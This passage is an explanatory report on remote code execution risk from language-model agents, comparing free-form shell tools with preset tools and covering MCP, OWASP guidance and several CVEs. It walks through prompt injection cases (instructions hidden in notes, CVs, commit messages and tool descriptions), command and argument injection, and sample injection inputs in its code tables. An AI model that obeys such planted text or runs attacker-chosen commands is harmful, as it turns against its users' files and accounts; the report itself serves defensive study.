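# Remote code execution risk from language models that can run commands: free-form commands and preset tools

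## How a language model comes to run a command

Remote code execution (RCE) is a security failure in which an outsider gets code of their choice to run on someone else's machine. Traditionally, the outsider exploits a bug in a server or browser. Many language models can now run commands, which gives outsiders another way to do this. For example, when a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the assistant searches the files, edits them and runs the test. Anyone who can influence the text the model reads may be able to influence which commands it runs.

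An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as write. Developers give agents access to a computer through two broad kinds of tools. A *free-form command tool* runs whatever command or code the model writes. A *preset tool* performs an operation that its developer fixed in advance, such as searching a folder, sending an email or looking up the weather, and the model fills in only the arguments.

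### One request, step by step

A language model only produces text, so other software has to run any command it writes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a user asks an agent which of their notes mention the word "invoice".

1. The host application (the program the user has open, such as a chat window or a code editor) sends the model the user's question together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary English and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and the type of each.
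2. The model picks a tool and writes a *tool call*, a structured message that names the tool and fills in its arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, the message also carries an identifier, so that the application can match the result to the call later. Nothing has happened on the computer yet.
3. The host application picks up the call and passes it on, perhaps after asking the user for approval.
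4. The *handler*, which is the code behind the tool, receives the arguments and does the work. Here it searches the notes.
5. The application adds the handler's output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either writes another tool call or answers the user.

The application repeats steps 2 to 5 as long as the model keeps producing tool calls, so one user request may set off a long chain of actions that the user never typed.

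The model never receives the handler's code. As Anthropic explains, it gets the schema before the call and the result afterwards. It therefore can't check whether the handler processes the arguments safely, so whoever wrote the handler is responsible for checking this.

Tools also differ in where the handler runs, which determines whose machine is at risk. In Anthropic's system, the developer's own application runs most tools, including bash, a shell-command tool for which Anthropic supplies only the schema. Anthropic's servers run a few others, including web search and a code-execution tool. The loop is the same for bash as for a tool that looks up the weather, and the message format doesn't mark either one as more dangerous.

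### Finding a word in a folder, two ways

With a free-form command tool, the model might answer the question about invoices with this call:

```json
{
  "name": "run_command",
  "arguments": { "command": "grep -rn invoice notes" }
}
```

`grep` is a standard text-search program, and the letters after it make it search subfolders and print line numbers. The handler passes the whole line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts `grep`.

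With a preset tool, the call looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_folder",
  "arguments": { "folder": "notes", "word": "invoice" }
}
```

The user gets the same list of matching lines either way, but the model decides more when it calls `run_command`. In that call, the model chose the program, its options and its target, and it could have used the same tool to delete the folder or download something. In the call to `search_folder`, the developer had already decided that a search would happen, and the model chose only where to look and what to look for. The model can't use this tool to delete anything, provided that the handler only searches.

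A schema does some of the work of holding the model to that menu, though less than one might hope. This is a definition for the search tool in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI applications find and call tools:

```json
{
  "name": "search_folder",
  "description": "Find lines that contain a word",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "folder": { "type": "string" },
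      "word": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["folder", "word"]
  }
}
```

Software that checks calls against this schema will reject a call that has no `word` or that gives a number for the folder. But it will accept any string as the folder, including the name of a folder the user never meant to share. A developer who anticipates this can write a tighter schema.

A tool can also have features of both kinds. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, includes a sample definition for a tool named `execute_sql`. It is formally a preset tool, with a fixed name, a fixed purpose and a schema, but one of its arguments is a database query, a small program that the model writes. The developer has therefore left most decisions about the database to the model.

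### Host, client and server

Before a common standard existed, the developer of each AI application had to write a separate connection to each outside service. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 so that a tool written once could work with many applications. In July 2026, the project's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's directory then listed over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

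Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three parts. The *host* is the AI application, which holds the conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces any security policy. A *server* is a separate program that offers tools. A *client* is a connector inside the host, which creates one client for each server. When the agent needs to know what a server offers, the client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back definitions like the one above. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server is meant to receive only the information it needs. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server should not be able to see into another.

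An MCP server can be a program on the user's own computer or a machine on the internet, and an attacker reaches the two by different routes. The word "server" is slightly misleading because it suggests the second kind. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, warned readers that MCP servers were usually programs that people install on their own computers.

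A *local* server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a child process (how it does so is disputed), and the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that a local server therefore runs under the user's identity and can access the user's files and settings, and that nobody can contact it from another machine. An outsider who wants to misuse it must normally work through the model or persuade the user to install a malicious server.

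A *remote* server runs on someone else's infrastructure and answers requests over the web, so an attacker may not need a language model to exploit it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that such a server is a web API, open to requests from any program and not only from AI assistants, and that it can have every flaw that other web APIs have. MCP leaves authentication optional. Padilla reports that by May 2026 the scanning company Censys could see more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet, and that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers he tested himself did not use OAuth, the usual standard for granting access. Some of those may use another kind of check, or offer only data meant to be public. But a stranger who finds an unprotected server can request a list of its tools and then call them.

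Under the specification, servers "MUST" validate all tool inputs, so the handler's author is responsible for checking arguments. There "SHOULD" also always be a human who can refuse a tool call, but in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. Willison urged developers to treat it as a requirement. He also described how approval can fail. In a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, a long run of blank space pushed the stolen data off the edge of the confirmation window, so the user saw a harmless message and a button.

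The Model Context Protocol also recommends that when a tool rejects an argument, clients pass the error to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This is useful when the model has got a date format wrong, but if an attacker is steering the model, the same feedback helps the attacker find out what the handler will accept.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in something the model will process later, such as a web page, a document, an email or a support ticket.

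The indirect form is more worrying for agents because the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The invoice search is vulnerable in the same way. If a stranger wrote one of the notes and included a line addressed to the model, a search that matches that line will add it to the conversation at step 5, and the model will process it before choosing its next tool call.

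Attackers can also reach the model through tool descriptions, which the model receives at step 1 and users seldom look at. In an attack that Invariant Labs named "tool poisoning", the developer of a malicious server puts instructions to the model in the description of an innocent-looking tool. As Willison notes, a server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved them, and MCP clients at the time did not alert users to the change.

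David C uses a comparison with SQL injection to explain why a model can't simply ignore instructions that come from the wrong place. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's note as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, gives the same explanation and adds that persistent attackers have kept getting past the markers developers put around untrusted text.

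Training helps with this problem, but a second difficulty would remain even if a model could label the source of every sentence perfectly. Agents often should follow instructions they find in outside sources. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, mentions a website that tells the visitor to enter a code from their inbox. An agent that ignores that instruction can't finish its task.

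Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn this into an informal impossibility argument. An email might request a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. Paying is right if the statement is true, but it is what the attacker wants if the statement is false. The email reads the same in both cases, so any fixed rule that blocks every such attack will also block some honest requests. They tested two commercial-grade detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a false claim of authority, and the detectors did about as well as guessing (0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The argument applies to these detectors because they examined only the email and had no information about what the user had authorised.

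It is less clear how much this argument proves about running commands. It holds only if the agent has no independent way to verify the claim, so it would not apply to an agent that could look up the approval in the accounts system. The examples also come from office email, where honest outside requests are common. Honest emails that need the recipient's agent to run a shell command must be much rarer, so a developer could use a less selective rule there without blocking many of them. Coding agents are in a worse position, because the files they work on are full of legitimate instructions to install software and run commands.

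In tests, prompt injections succeed much less often than they used to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, cites an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which injections succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

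Those results are good, but they cover only particular sets of attacks. Even if we treat the 129 scenarios as independent trials, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent (the usual 95 percent bound), and an attacker who can plant text on thousands of pages doesn't need a high rate. Attackers can also adapt. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an automated attacker keep adjusting its story to the context, its success rate against an email assistant rose from under 1 percent to 96.7 percent. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the company compared the most effective real attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people.

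David C argues that developers should treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can trick it into using. On this view, they should plan for the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent's tools, so the choice of tools matters more than how well the model behaves.

### The security vocabulary

A *sink* is the point in a program where data takes effect, such as a call that starts a process or fetches a web address. In most of the flaws discussed here, outside text reaches a sink without a proper check.

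*Command injection* is a flaw in which text meant as data runs as part of an operating-system command. If the handler of `search_folder` pasted the word into a command line and passed that line to a shell, a word containing characters with a special meaning in the shell could add another command. Willison quotes a notification tool with this mistake and says that programmers can easily fix such errors, unlike prompt injection.

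An attacker can achieve *remote code execution* through command injection. They can also achieve it by steering a model that has a free-form command tool, which works even if the handler has no bug.

In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an outsider makes a server send network requests to a destination the outsider chooses. This can do damage because the server can often reach places the outsider can't, such as internal company systems or the metadata service where a cloud machine gets its own passwords and keys.

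A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits the files, network and processes a program can reach. It restricts what a successful injection can affect, but does not prevent the injection.

*CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities in particular products, each with its own number. *CWE* (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public catalogue of the types of mistake behind them, so hundreds of CVE entries may point to the single CWE entry for command injection. *CVSS* (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches it, what access or help from a user the attack requires, and how much damage the attack does. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. Most advisories quote the base score, which measures how bad a successful attack would be, not how likely one is.

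### Two questions

If an attacker has slipped a line into one of the user's notes, an agent with `run_command` gives them access to an entire shell, while an agent with only `search_folder` gives them a search and whatever the handler's mistakes add to it. How much preset tools reduce the risk therefore depends on how common those mistakes are and on what else limits the damage when one occurs.

The other question is how to classify a given case. Suppose the line in the note does lead the agent to run a command through `run_command`. Code chosen by an outsider has then run on someone else's machine, which is the definition of remote code execution. But the tool is meant to run commands, the user installed it on purpose, and no programmer made an identifiable error that could be corrected. A maintainer could reasonably file the report as a vulnerability or close it as intended behaviour. The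 label matters because a CVE entry generally leads people to write and install a patch, while "intended behaviour" leaves users to protect themselves.

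## The case for replacing free-form command tools with preset ones

The most direct way to limit what a hijacked agent can do is to take away its shell. With a free-form command tool, whoever steers the model has every permission of the account the agent runs under. If that account can read the user's saved passwords or publish to the company's website, the attacker can too. A patch wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't require a bug in the code that runs the commands.

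Reviewing a free-form command tool in advance doesn't help much. The handler for `run_command` may be three lines long, but what the agent does with it depends on commands that the model hasn't written yet. With a preset tool such as `search_folder`, a reviewer can read the whole handler and, at least in principle, work out everything it could do. The developer can also give each preset tool separate permissions. The search tool might run under an account that can only read the notes folder, while a tool that sends email has only the mail server's password. With a shell, the developer doesn't know which command will come next, so the account needs all of those permissions all the time.

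Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, made a similar argument in comments to ReversingLabs. Nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but a developer can set exactly what it can access. He said that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, the incident becomes a log entry rather than a breach.

### OWASP's file-writing example

The best-known version of this advice comes from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks for developers. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its list for language-model applications, names three root causes of harmful actions by these applications: functions they don't need, permissions they don't need, and too much autonomy, as when an application deletes documents without asking anyone.

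OWASP's remedies include avoiding "open-ended extensions" where possible. "Extension" is its word for a tool, and its examples are tools that run a shell command or fetch a URL. The URL tool performs one fixed operation, so it is a preset tool, but OWASP groups it with the shell because its argument can point almost anywhere. OWASP objects to tools that allow too much, which can be free-form or preset.

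OWASP illustrates the advice with an application that needs to write output to a file. Suppose the output is a weekly report. With a shell tool, the model writes a command that creates the file, and the handler passes the command to the shell. The application needs only that kind of command, but the shell accepts others too, so an attacker who steers the model can delete old reports or copy them to another machine.

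OWASP's alternative is a tool that only writes files. In Python, its handler could be this short:

```python
def write_report(name, text):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9-]{1,40}", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid report name")
    (REPORTS_FOLDER / f"{name}.txt").write_text(text)
```

The check accepts only names of up to 40 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens, so the model can't use the name to reach another folder. The last line saves the text in the reports folder without starting a shell. An attacker who steers the model can still write a false report or overwrite a real one, but can't use this tool to read a file, start a program or contact another machine. Critics of preset tools worry about mistakes such as leaving out the name check, which might let an attacker overwrite a file that the computer later runs.

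Permissions provide a second barrier if the developer makes a mistake in the tool. OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's email through a tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool that could only read mail would prevent this, and so would read-only access to the mail account, even if the tool still had its sending function.

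Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* similarly recommends tools that do one specific thing, such as reading one type of user setting, over a tool that can execute any shell command.

### The 2026 edition

OWASP published a new edition of the list in August 2026 and moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP still tells developers to minimise the number of tools and each tool's functions and permissions. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing company Citadelo, says the remedies changed little and include avoiding open-ended tools "altogether", again with shell commands and URL fetching as examples. OWASP's 2025 text said to avoid them "where possible", so the stricter wording may be Citadelo's own.

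A vote among practitioners determined three quarters of each risk's position in the new ranking, and incident data determined the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the data supported the voters' view that Excessive Agency had become a bigger problem.

This supports removing shells only indirectly. The category also covers unnecessary permissions and missing approval steps, so it includes both an agent with a shell and an email assistant that sends messages it shouldn't. The ranking suggests that overly broad access causes real damage, but it doesn't measure how much of that damage came through free-form tools.

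Narrow tools limit damage from a model's own mistakes as well as from attackers, and OWASP's definition of Excessive Agency includes such mistakes. OWASP still ranks prompt injection first, though it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The low count could mean that attackers seldom hijack agents, in which case there may be less reason to restrict the tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to block injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check from the counts.

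### A calculator that ran Python

An early example of the problem is LLMMathChain, a component for answering maths questions. In early 2023 it was part of LangChain, a popular framework of ready-made parts for building applications on language models. Language models were unreliable at calculation, so LLMMathChain had the model write Python code, ran the code and returned the result.

LLMMathChain would run any Python code the model wrote, including code that had nothing to do with maths. A user of a website built on it could word a "maths question" so that the model wrote code to read, for example, a secret key from the server's settings. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.142)* (2023) traces the flaw to `exec` and `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code, and tells developers to upgrade to version 0.0.142 or later. The flaw received the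 identifier CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

LLMMathChain is one of the best examples in favor of preset tools. A calculator needs numbers, operators and a few functions such as square roots. It doesn't need the server's files or network, so removing access to them wouldn't limit honest users.

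A narrower tool can still be unsafe. GitLab's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function* describes a flaw in a later version of LangChain that let an attacker run code through numexpr, a library meant for evaluating numerical expressions. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.0.308.

### Looking for the same mistake in other frameworks

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues used their three-stage system, LLMSmith, to search 11 frameworks for similar problems. They presented the work at a major computer security conference in 2024.

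1. It analyses a framework's source code without running it, looking for chains of function calls that connect the functions app developers use to hazardous ones such as `exec`. The researchers then test on their own machines whether an attacker could exploit each chain.
2. It looks for apps that may be affected. It scans public code repositories for apps that use the vulnerable functions, takes keywords from their descriptions, and uses these to search app markets for similar apps whose code isn't public.
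3. It tries to exploit the apps through prompts. The tests include checking that an app has really run some code, since a model can also make up a believable result, and trying ways around any protections.

The first stage took about 20 seconds and produced 51 call chains, with a false positive rate of 13.7 percent. The researchers confirmed 20 vulnerabilities from these chains. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers acknowledged 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities. Thirteen received CVE numbers, including six with a severity score of 9.8.

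One of the chains begins with a LangChain function that creates an agent for answering questions about a table of data. The user types a question, LangChain inserts it into a prompt, the model writes Python code to answer it, and a tool passes that code to `exec`. Every step is intentional, so an attacker only has to ask, in ordinary language, for something that leads the model to write harmful code. Liu and colleagues point out that people with little knowledge of computer security can therefore carry out such attacks. The attacks are also hard to filter, because many different prompts can lead the model to write the same code.

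The researchers then attacked 51 apps and succeeded against 17. They achieved remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in the other.

A third is a high success rate, but the researchers had picked apps they thought likely to be vulnerable, so it doesn't apply to language-model apps in general. Models were also much easier to manipulate in 2023. The attacks failed against the other 34 apps. Liu and colleagues list several obstacles that can hinder an attacker, including prompt filters, isolated processes and restricted networks, so an attacker who gets an app to run model-written code can't always take control of the server.

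The study's lack of a comparison group is the more serious limitation for choosing between tools. The study shows that attackers can exploit apps that run model-written code, but not how much safer those apps would be with preset tools. Measuring that would require attacking both versions of the apps.

### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at Pwn2Own

Those frameworks are now old, but researchers attacked three of the leading coding agents in May 2026 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays people to demonstrate previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) gives an account by a researcher who took part in the disclosure process.

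| Coding agent | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | One failed; one team found a flaw already known; the flaws were mostly new |
| Anthropic Claude Code | 4 | The teams found similar flaws; two had already come up in the contest |
| Cursor | 2 | Both succeeded in full |

Trend Micro reports only one outright failure in 11 attempts, which shows that skilled attackers could find a way into all three products. A typical attack may not succeed as often, because the contestants were specialists who had prepared in advance, and an unusually large number of entrants withdrew before their turn.

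Trend Micro traces the problems in all three agents to similar sources. The agents rely on common developer tools that have gained many capabilities, some of which become liabilities when a language model uses the tools. The agents also ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge.

The second problem is a good argument for preset tools. Users can understand a request to save a report called "week-12", but many don't know enough to judge a long shell command. The first problem is harder to interpret because Trend Micro was still withholding details of the flaws. If the attacks depended on the agent being free to write any command, preset tools would have blocked them. But if they exploited an overpowered program that the agent had a legitimate reason to use, a preset tool that called the same program might have the same flaw.

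### What agents would lose

One objection to preset tools is that people use coding agents largely because the agents can run arbitrary commands. Programmers don't want to write a new handler every time the agent needs another program.

A lot of what coding agents do is fairly routine. The Trend Micro researcher who used them to hunt for bugs was surprised by how simple their methods were. They mostly searched text with `grep`, looked for files with `find`, ran some simple Python and downloaded related material. Preset tools can handle the searching and file-finding without much loss. An agent that only explains a codebase, or reviews a proposed change and leaves comments, probably doesn't need a shell.

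Outside programming, the objection is weaker still. An assistant that sorts email, books meetings or scores job applications repeats a few operations that its developer can list. The same is true of routine server maintenance, such as restarting a service or fetching yesterday's logs. Developers would have to write more handlers, and the agent would sometimes have to tell a user that it can't do something, but that seems better than giving a shell to an agent that reads strangers' emails.

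Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, thinks this approach could make systems less secure. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting that agency makes the system less capable and less safe. He may be right about an agent that repairs software, since nobody can list in advance every command a repair will need. But the argument doesn't apply to an email assistant, which can't repair much and would keep all the functions it uses.

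Some work does need open-ended execution. When a program won't build on one machine, the next useful command depends on the output of the last one. Data analysis is similar once the questions go beyond totals and averages, because each analysis requires a new program. A developer could add preset tools for the most common steps, but the agent would get stuck on the unusual cases where people most want help.

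Preset tools may not stop an attacker from running code, even when the list of operations is short. For example, a coding agent might have no shell and only two tools, one that edits files in the project and one that runs the project's tests. The test tool takes no arguments, so the model can't use them to inject a command. But tests are programs, and an attacker who steers the model can have it write harmful code into a test and then run the tests. The code then runs on the programmer's machine, even though both tools' handlers work correctly.

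A developer could block this route by forbidding changes to the test files, but the tests also run the program itself, which the agent has to edit to be useful. A person could read every change before the tests run, but that would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Otherwise, the tests have to run in a sandbox, where harmful code can't do much damage.

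## The case that preset tools move the danger into their arguments

Removing `run_command` stops the model from calling a shell directly, but the handler of a preset tool can still start one. If the handler puts the model's text into a shell command without escaping it, an attacker who steers the model can run their own shell commands through the preset tool.

On this view, a preset tool can leave users worse off because the danger is harder to see. Someone who installs a shell tool knows that it can run anything, and may keep it in a container or read each command before approving it. They see less reason to be careful with a tool called `write_file`. Its name, description and schema suggest a single limited operation, but the limits depend on the handler's code, which most users never read.

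### From the argument to the sink

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, traced the route that an attacker's text takes through the code of real MCP servers:

1. The attacker puts text where the model will process it, such as a chat message or a document.
2. The model chooses a tool and copies the attacker's text, or something based on it, into an argument.
3. Software checks the call against the schema. If the schema asks for a string, any string passes.
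4. The handler receives the argument and may send it through several functions, which can check it, change it or join it to other text.
5. The text reaches a sink, such as a function that starts a process, opens a file or fetches a web address.

The schema describes the argument at step 3, but the danger depends on the sink at step 5. A semicolon in a valid string is ordinary punctuation if the string becomes the text of a note, but in a shell it ends one command and lets another begin.

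A schema may not rule out dangerous arguments, as one server in the study, lanhu-mcp, shows. Its `lanhu_say` tool handles project messages and takes a web address, which the schema declares as a string. The handler extracts a project ID from the address and uses it to build a file path. The developer assumed that the ID would be a number but never checked, so an ID made of directory names can lead the handler to files outside the intended folder. Declaring the argument as a number wouldn't have solved this, since the ID is only part of the address. Ordinary testing may also miss the problem, because models normally supply a well-formed address with a numeric ID.

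Reading a tool's description doesn't help much either. Sun and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that uses a language model to judge servers from their tool descriptions and metadata. It missed 95 of 130 servers with known flaws of this kind, and flagged 32 of another 130 in which two experts had found no such flaws. The test wasn't neutral, because the researchers' own system had found 67 of the vulnerable servers. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a tool that saves files can have the same description whether or not its handler uses a shell.

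### Text joined into a shell command

OWASP suggested replacing a shell with a tool that only writes files. bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop, has such a tool, `computer_write_file`. The model supplies a path and the file's contents. Sun and colleagues found that the handler inserts the path into shell commands that start with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The handler doesn't check the path or escape it (mark special characters so that the shell treats them as ordinary ones). A path with the right punctuation therefore ends the intended command and starts another, which runs with administrator rights inside bytebot's container.

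The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added an entry for the flaw in July 2026. The entry, *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026), classifies the flaw as operating-system command injection (CWE-78) and lists no fixed version.

bytebot is a striking example, but it may overstate what such a bug usually adds. An agent that operates a desktop may be able to open a terminal there and type commands, in which case an attacker who steers it could run code without the bug. The bug would then add only the administrator rights, and the container would still stand between the attacker and the rest of the machine. The same mistake would matter more in an assistant whose only tool saved weekly reports. There, it would turn an attacker who could write a false report into one who could run any program.

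### Text read as an option

The usual fix for command injection is to stop using the shell. The handler gives the operating system a list, with the program first and each argument as a separate item, instead of one line of text. Semicolons and similar characters lose their special meaning because no shell interprets them.

The program still interprets its own arguments. Most command-line programs treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, a setting that changes what the program does. *Argument injection* is a flaw in which a permitted program treats text that was meant to be data as an option.

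*CWE-88*, the entry for this flaw in the non-profit MITRE's catalogue, gives the example of a program that lists a file. The programmer allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the file's name, which rules out shell punctuation and paths to other folders. But a name that starts with a hyphen is still allowed, and the listing program reads it as an option. The right letters after the hyphen make the program list the whole directory and everything below it.

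That leak is fairly minor. Other programs have options that write to a file or start another program, and MITRE's list of real cases includes several in which attackers could run code this way.

Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, has an option that sends its output to a file. The MCP project publishes its own server for git, and until December 2025 two of the server's tools passed the model's text straight to git. According to MITRE's record of CVE-2025-68144 (2025), git treated any text that looked like an option as an option, so an attacker could overwrite files. The fixed version rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, then checks that the value refers to a real version of the code.

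Another server, git-mcp-server, has had both kinds of flaw. Its handlers originally assembled git commands as text and passed them to a shell. The project's advisory on GitHub demonstrates an attack in which the user only asks to see a repository's history. One of the commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) contains instructions that lead the model to call a second tool with an argument that runs a command. The user has to approve both calls unless they have turned on automatic approval.

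One of the vulnerable commands already contained `--`, which tells many programs to treat everything after it as data. It didn't help, because the shell processes the whole line before git starts. Version 2.1.5 replaced `exec`, which uses a shell, with `execFile`, which takes a list of arguments, as the security company SentinelOne explains. But an argument list doesn't prevent attackers from supplying a git option where a tool expects the name of a version. In September 2026, OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) described a flaw of this kind in three of the server's tools, which let attackers write files outside the repository.

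### Text evaluated as an expression

Some tools take a formula as an argument and calculate the result. Langroid, a Python framework for building applications on language models, includes a ready-made agent called LanceDocChatAgent. The model fills in a query plan, a structured message with a field named `dataframe_calc` for a calculation on a table. The agent passed that field to the `eval` function of pandas, a Python library for working with tables.

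`eval` could do more than arithmetic. NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail* warns that an attacker could use the field to make the agent run malicious commands and compromise the machine. The attack doesn't need a shell or a command line, so argument lists and separators don't stop it. The handler also can't treat the expression as plain text, because the tool's purpose is to evaluate it.

Langroid's developers chose to filter the input. Tenable's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) says version 0.53.15 does this by default for the most common attacks, and the developers also added warnings to the documentation. They had also put a filter in another Langroid agent, TableChatAgent, after a similar flaw, but that filter failed. The security company Averlon explains in *CVE-2026-25481* that one of the filter's checks returned "false" for invalid input when it should have stopped with an error. An attacker could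 then chain permitted table operations to reach Python's `eval`, which runs any Python expression. Langroid fixed this flaw in version 0.59.32.

It is debatable whether these agents count as preset tools. The developers fixed the format of the message, but the model writes a small program in one of its fields, much as it does with MCP's sample `execute_sql` tool. Someone who favours preset tools could argue that Langroid left this field too open. A stricter version might let the model pick only a column and one of a few calculations, such as a sum or an average.

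*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives that answer some support. It reviews 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and identifies 41 that worked only through a language model's actions. In 20 of those, the application ran code or an expression the model had generated. Seven depended on the model choosing a tool or filling in the tool's arguments. The flaws date from 2023 to 2025, however, so recent MCP servers are probably under-represented.

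### One search tool, four versions

The tool that searches a user's notes for the word "invoice" shows what each fix achieves. Here are four ways to write the line of its handler that runs the search, without the code that collects the results:

```python
# 1. Shell string
subprocess.run(f"grep -rn {word} {folder}", shell=True)

# 2. Argument list
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", word, folder])

# 3. Argument list with an end-of-options separator
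subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", "--", word, folder])

# 4. Choice from a fixed list
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", "--", WORDS[word], FOLDERS[folder]])
```

In the fourth version, `WORDS` and `FOLDERS` are short tables that the developer wrote, and Python raises an error if the model passes a value that isn't in them.

Four harmless inputs are enough to tell the versions apart. All four are strings, so they would all pass the tool's original schema.

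| Input | Shell string | Argument list | List with separator | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word `x; echo MARKER` | Shell runs `echo`, which prints MARKER | Searches for that text | Searches for that text | Error |
| Word `--version` | `grep` prints its version number | `grep` prints its version number | Searches for that text | Error |
| Word `M.RKER` | Finds "MARKER" | Finds "MARKER" | Finds "MARKER" | Error |
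| Folder `private` | Searches it | Searches it | Searches it | Error |

An attacker who controls the shell string can do anything `run_command` would have allowed. `echo` only prints text, but the shell would have started any other program the same way.

Passing the arguments as a list removes the shell, and the remaining risk depends on the program. `grep` has no option for starting other programs, so argument injection would do limited damage here. If the handler used `find`, which can start another program for each file it finds, the same mistake could let an attacker run code.

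The separator closes that gap for `grep`, but it doesn't work reliably for `find`. In git, the same two hyphens mark where file names begin, so a handler can't put them before a version name. That may be why the MCP project's git server rejects leading hyphens instead.

Even with the separator, `grep` treats the word as a pattern in which a full stop matches any character. Searching for a single full stop would match every line that isn't empty, so an attacker could pull the whole folder's text into the conversation. The `-F` option makes `grep` search for the literal text. None of the first three versions checks the folder, so the model can search any folder that the handler's account can read.

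The fixed list stops all of these inputs. The developer can also put the permitted values in the schema to show the model its options. The handler should still check each value it receives, because a stranger can call a remote server without using a model. An attacker who steers the model can still run any search on the list, and the results will enter the conversation along with any instructions hidden in the notes.

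The fourth version is also of little use for searching, since users can't look for a word the developer didn't anticipate. A more practical design would limit the folder to a fixed list but accept any search word, keeping the separator and `-F`. The attacker could then search the permitted folders for anything, which is more than the fourth version allows but far less than a shell would.

### A ticket site with one preset tool

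Command injection is one of several old web flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) discusses eight, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. It describes documented cases of five and constructed scenarios for the other three. According to the paper, the flaw is usually in a component that uses the model's output without checking it, and the model carries the attacker's text to that component.

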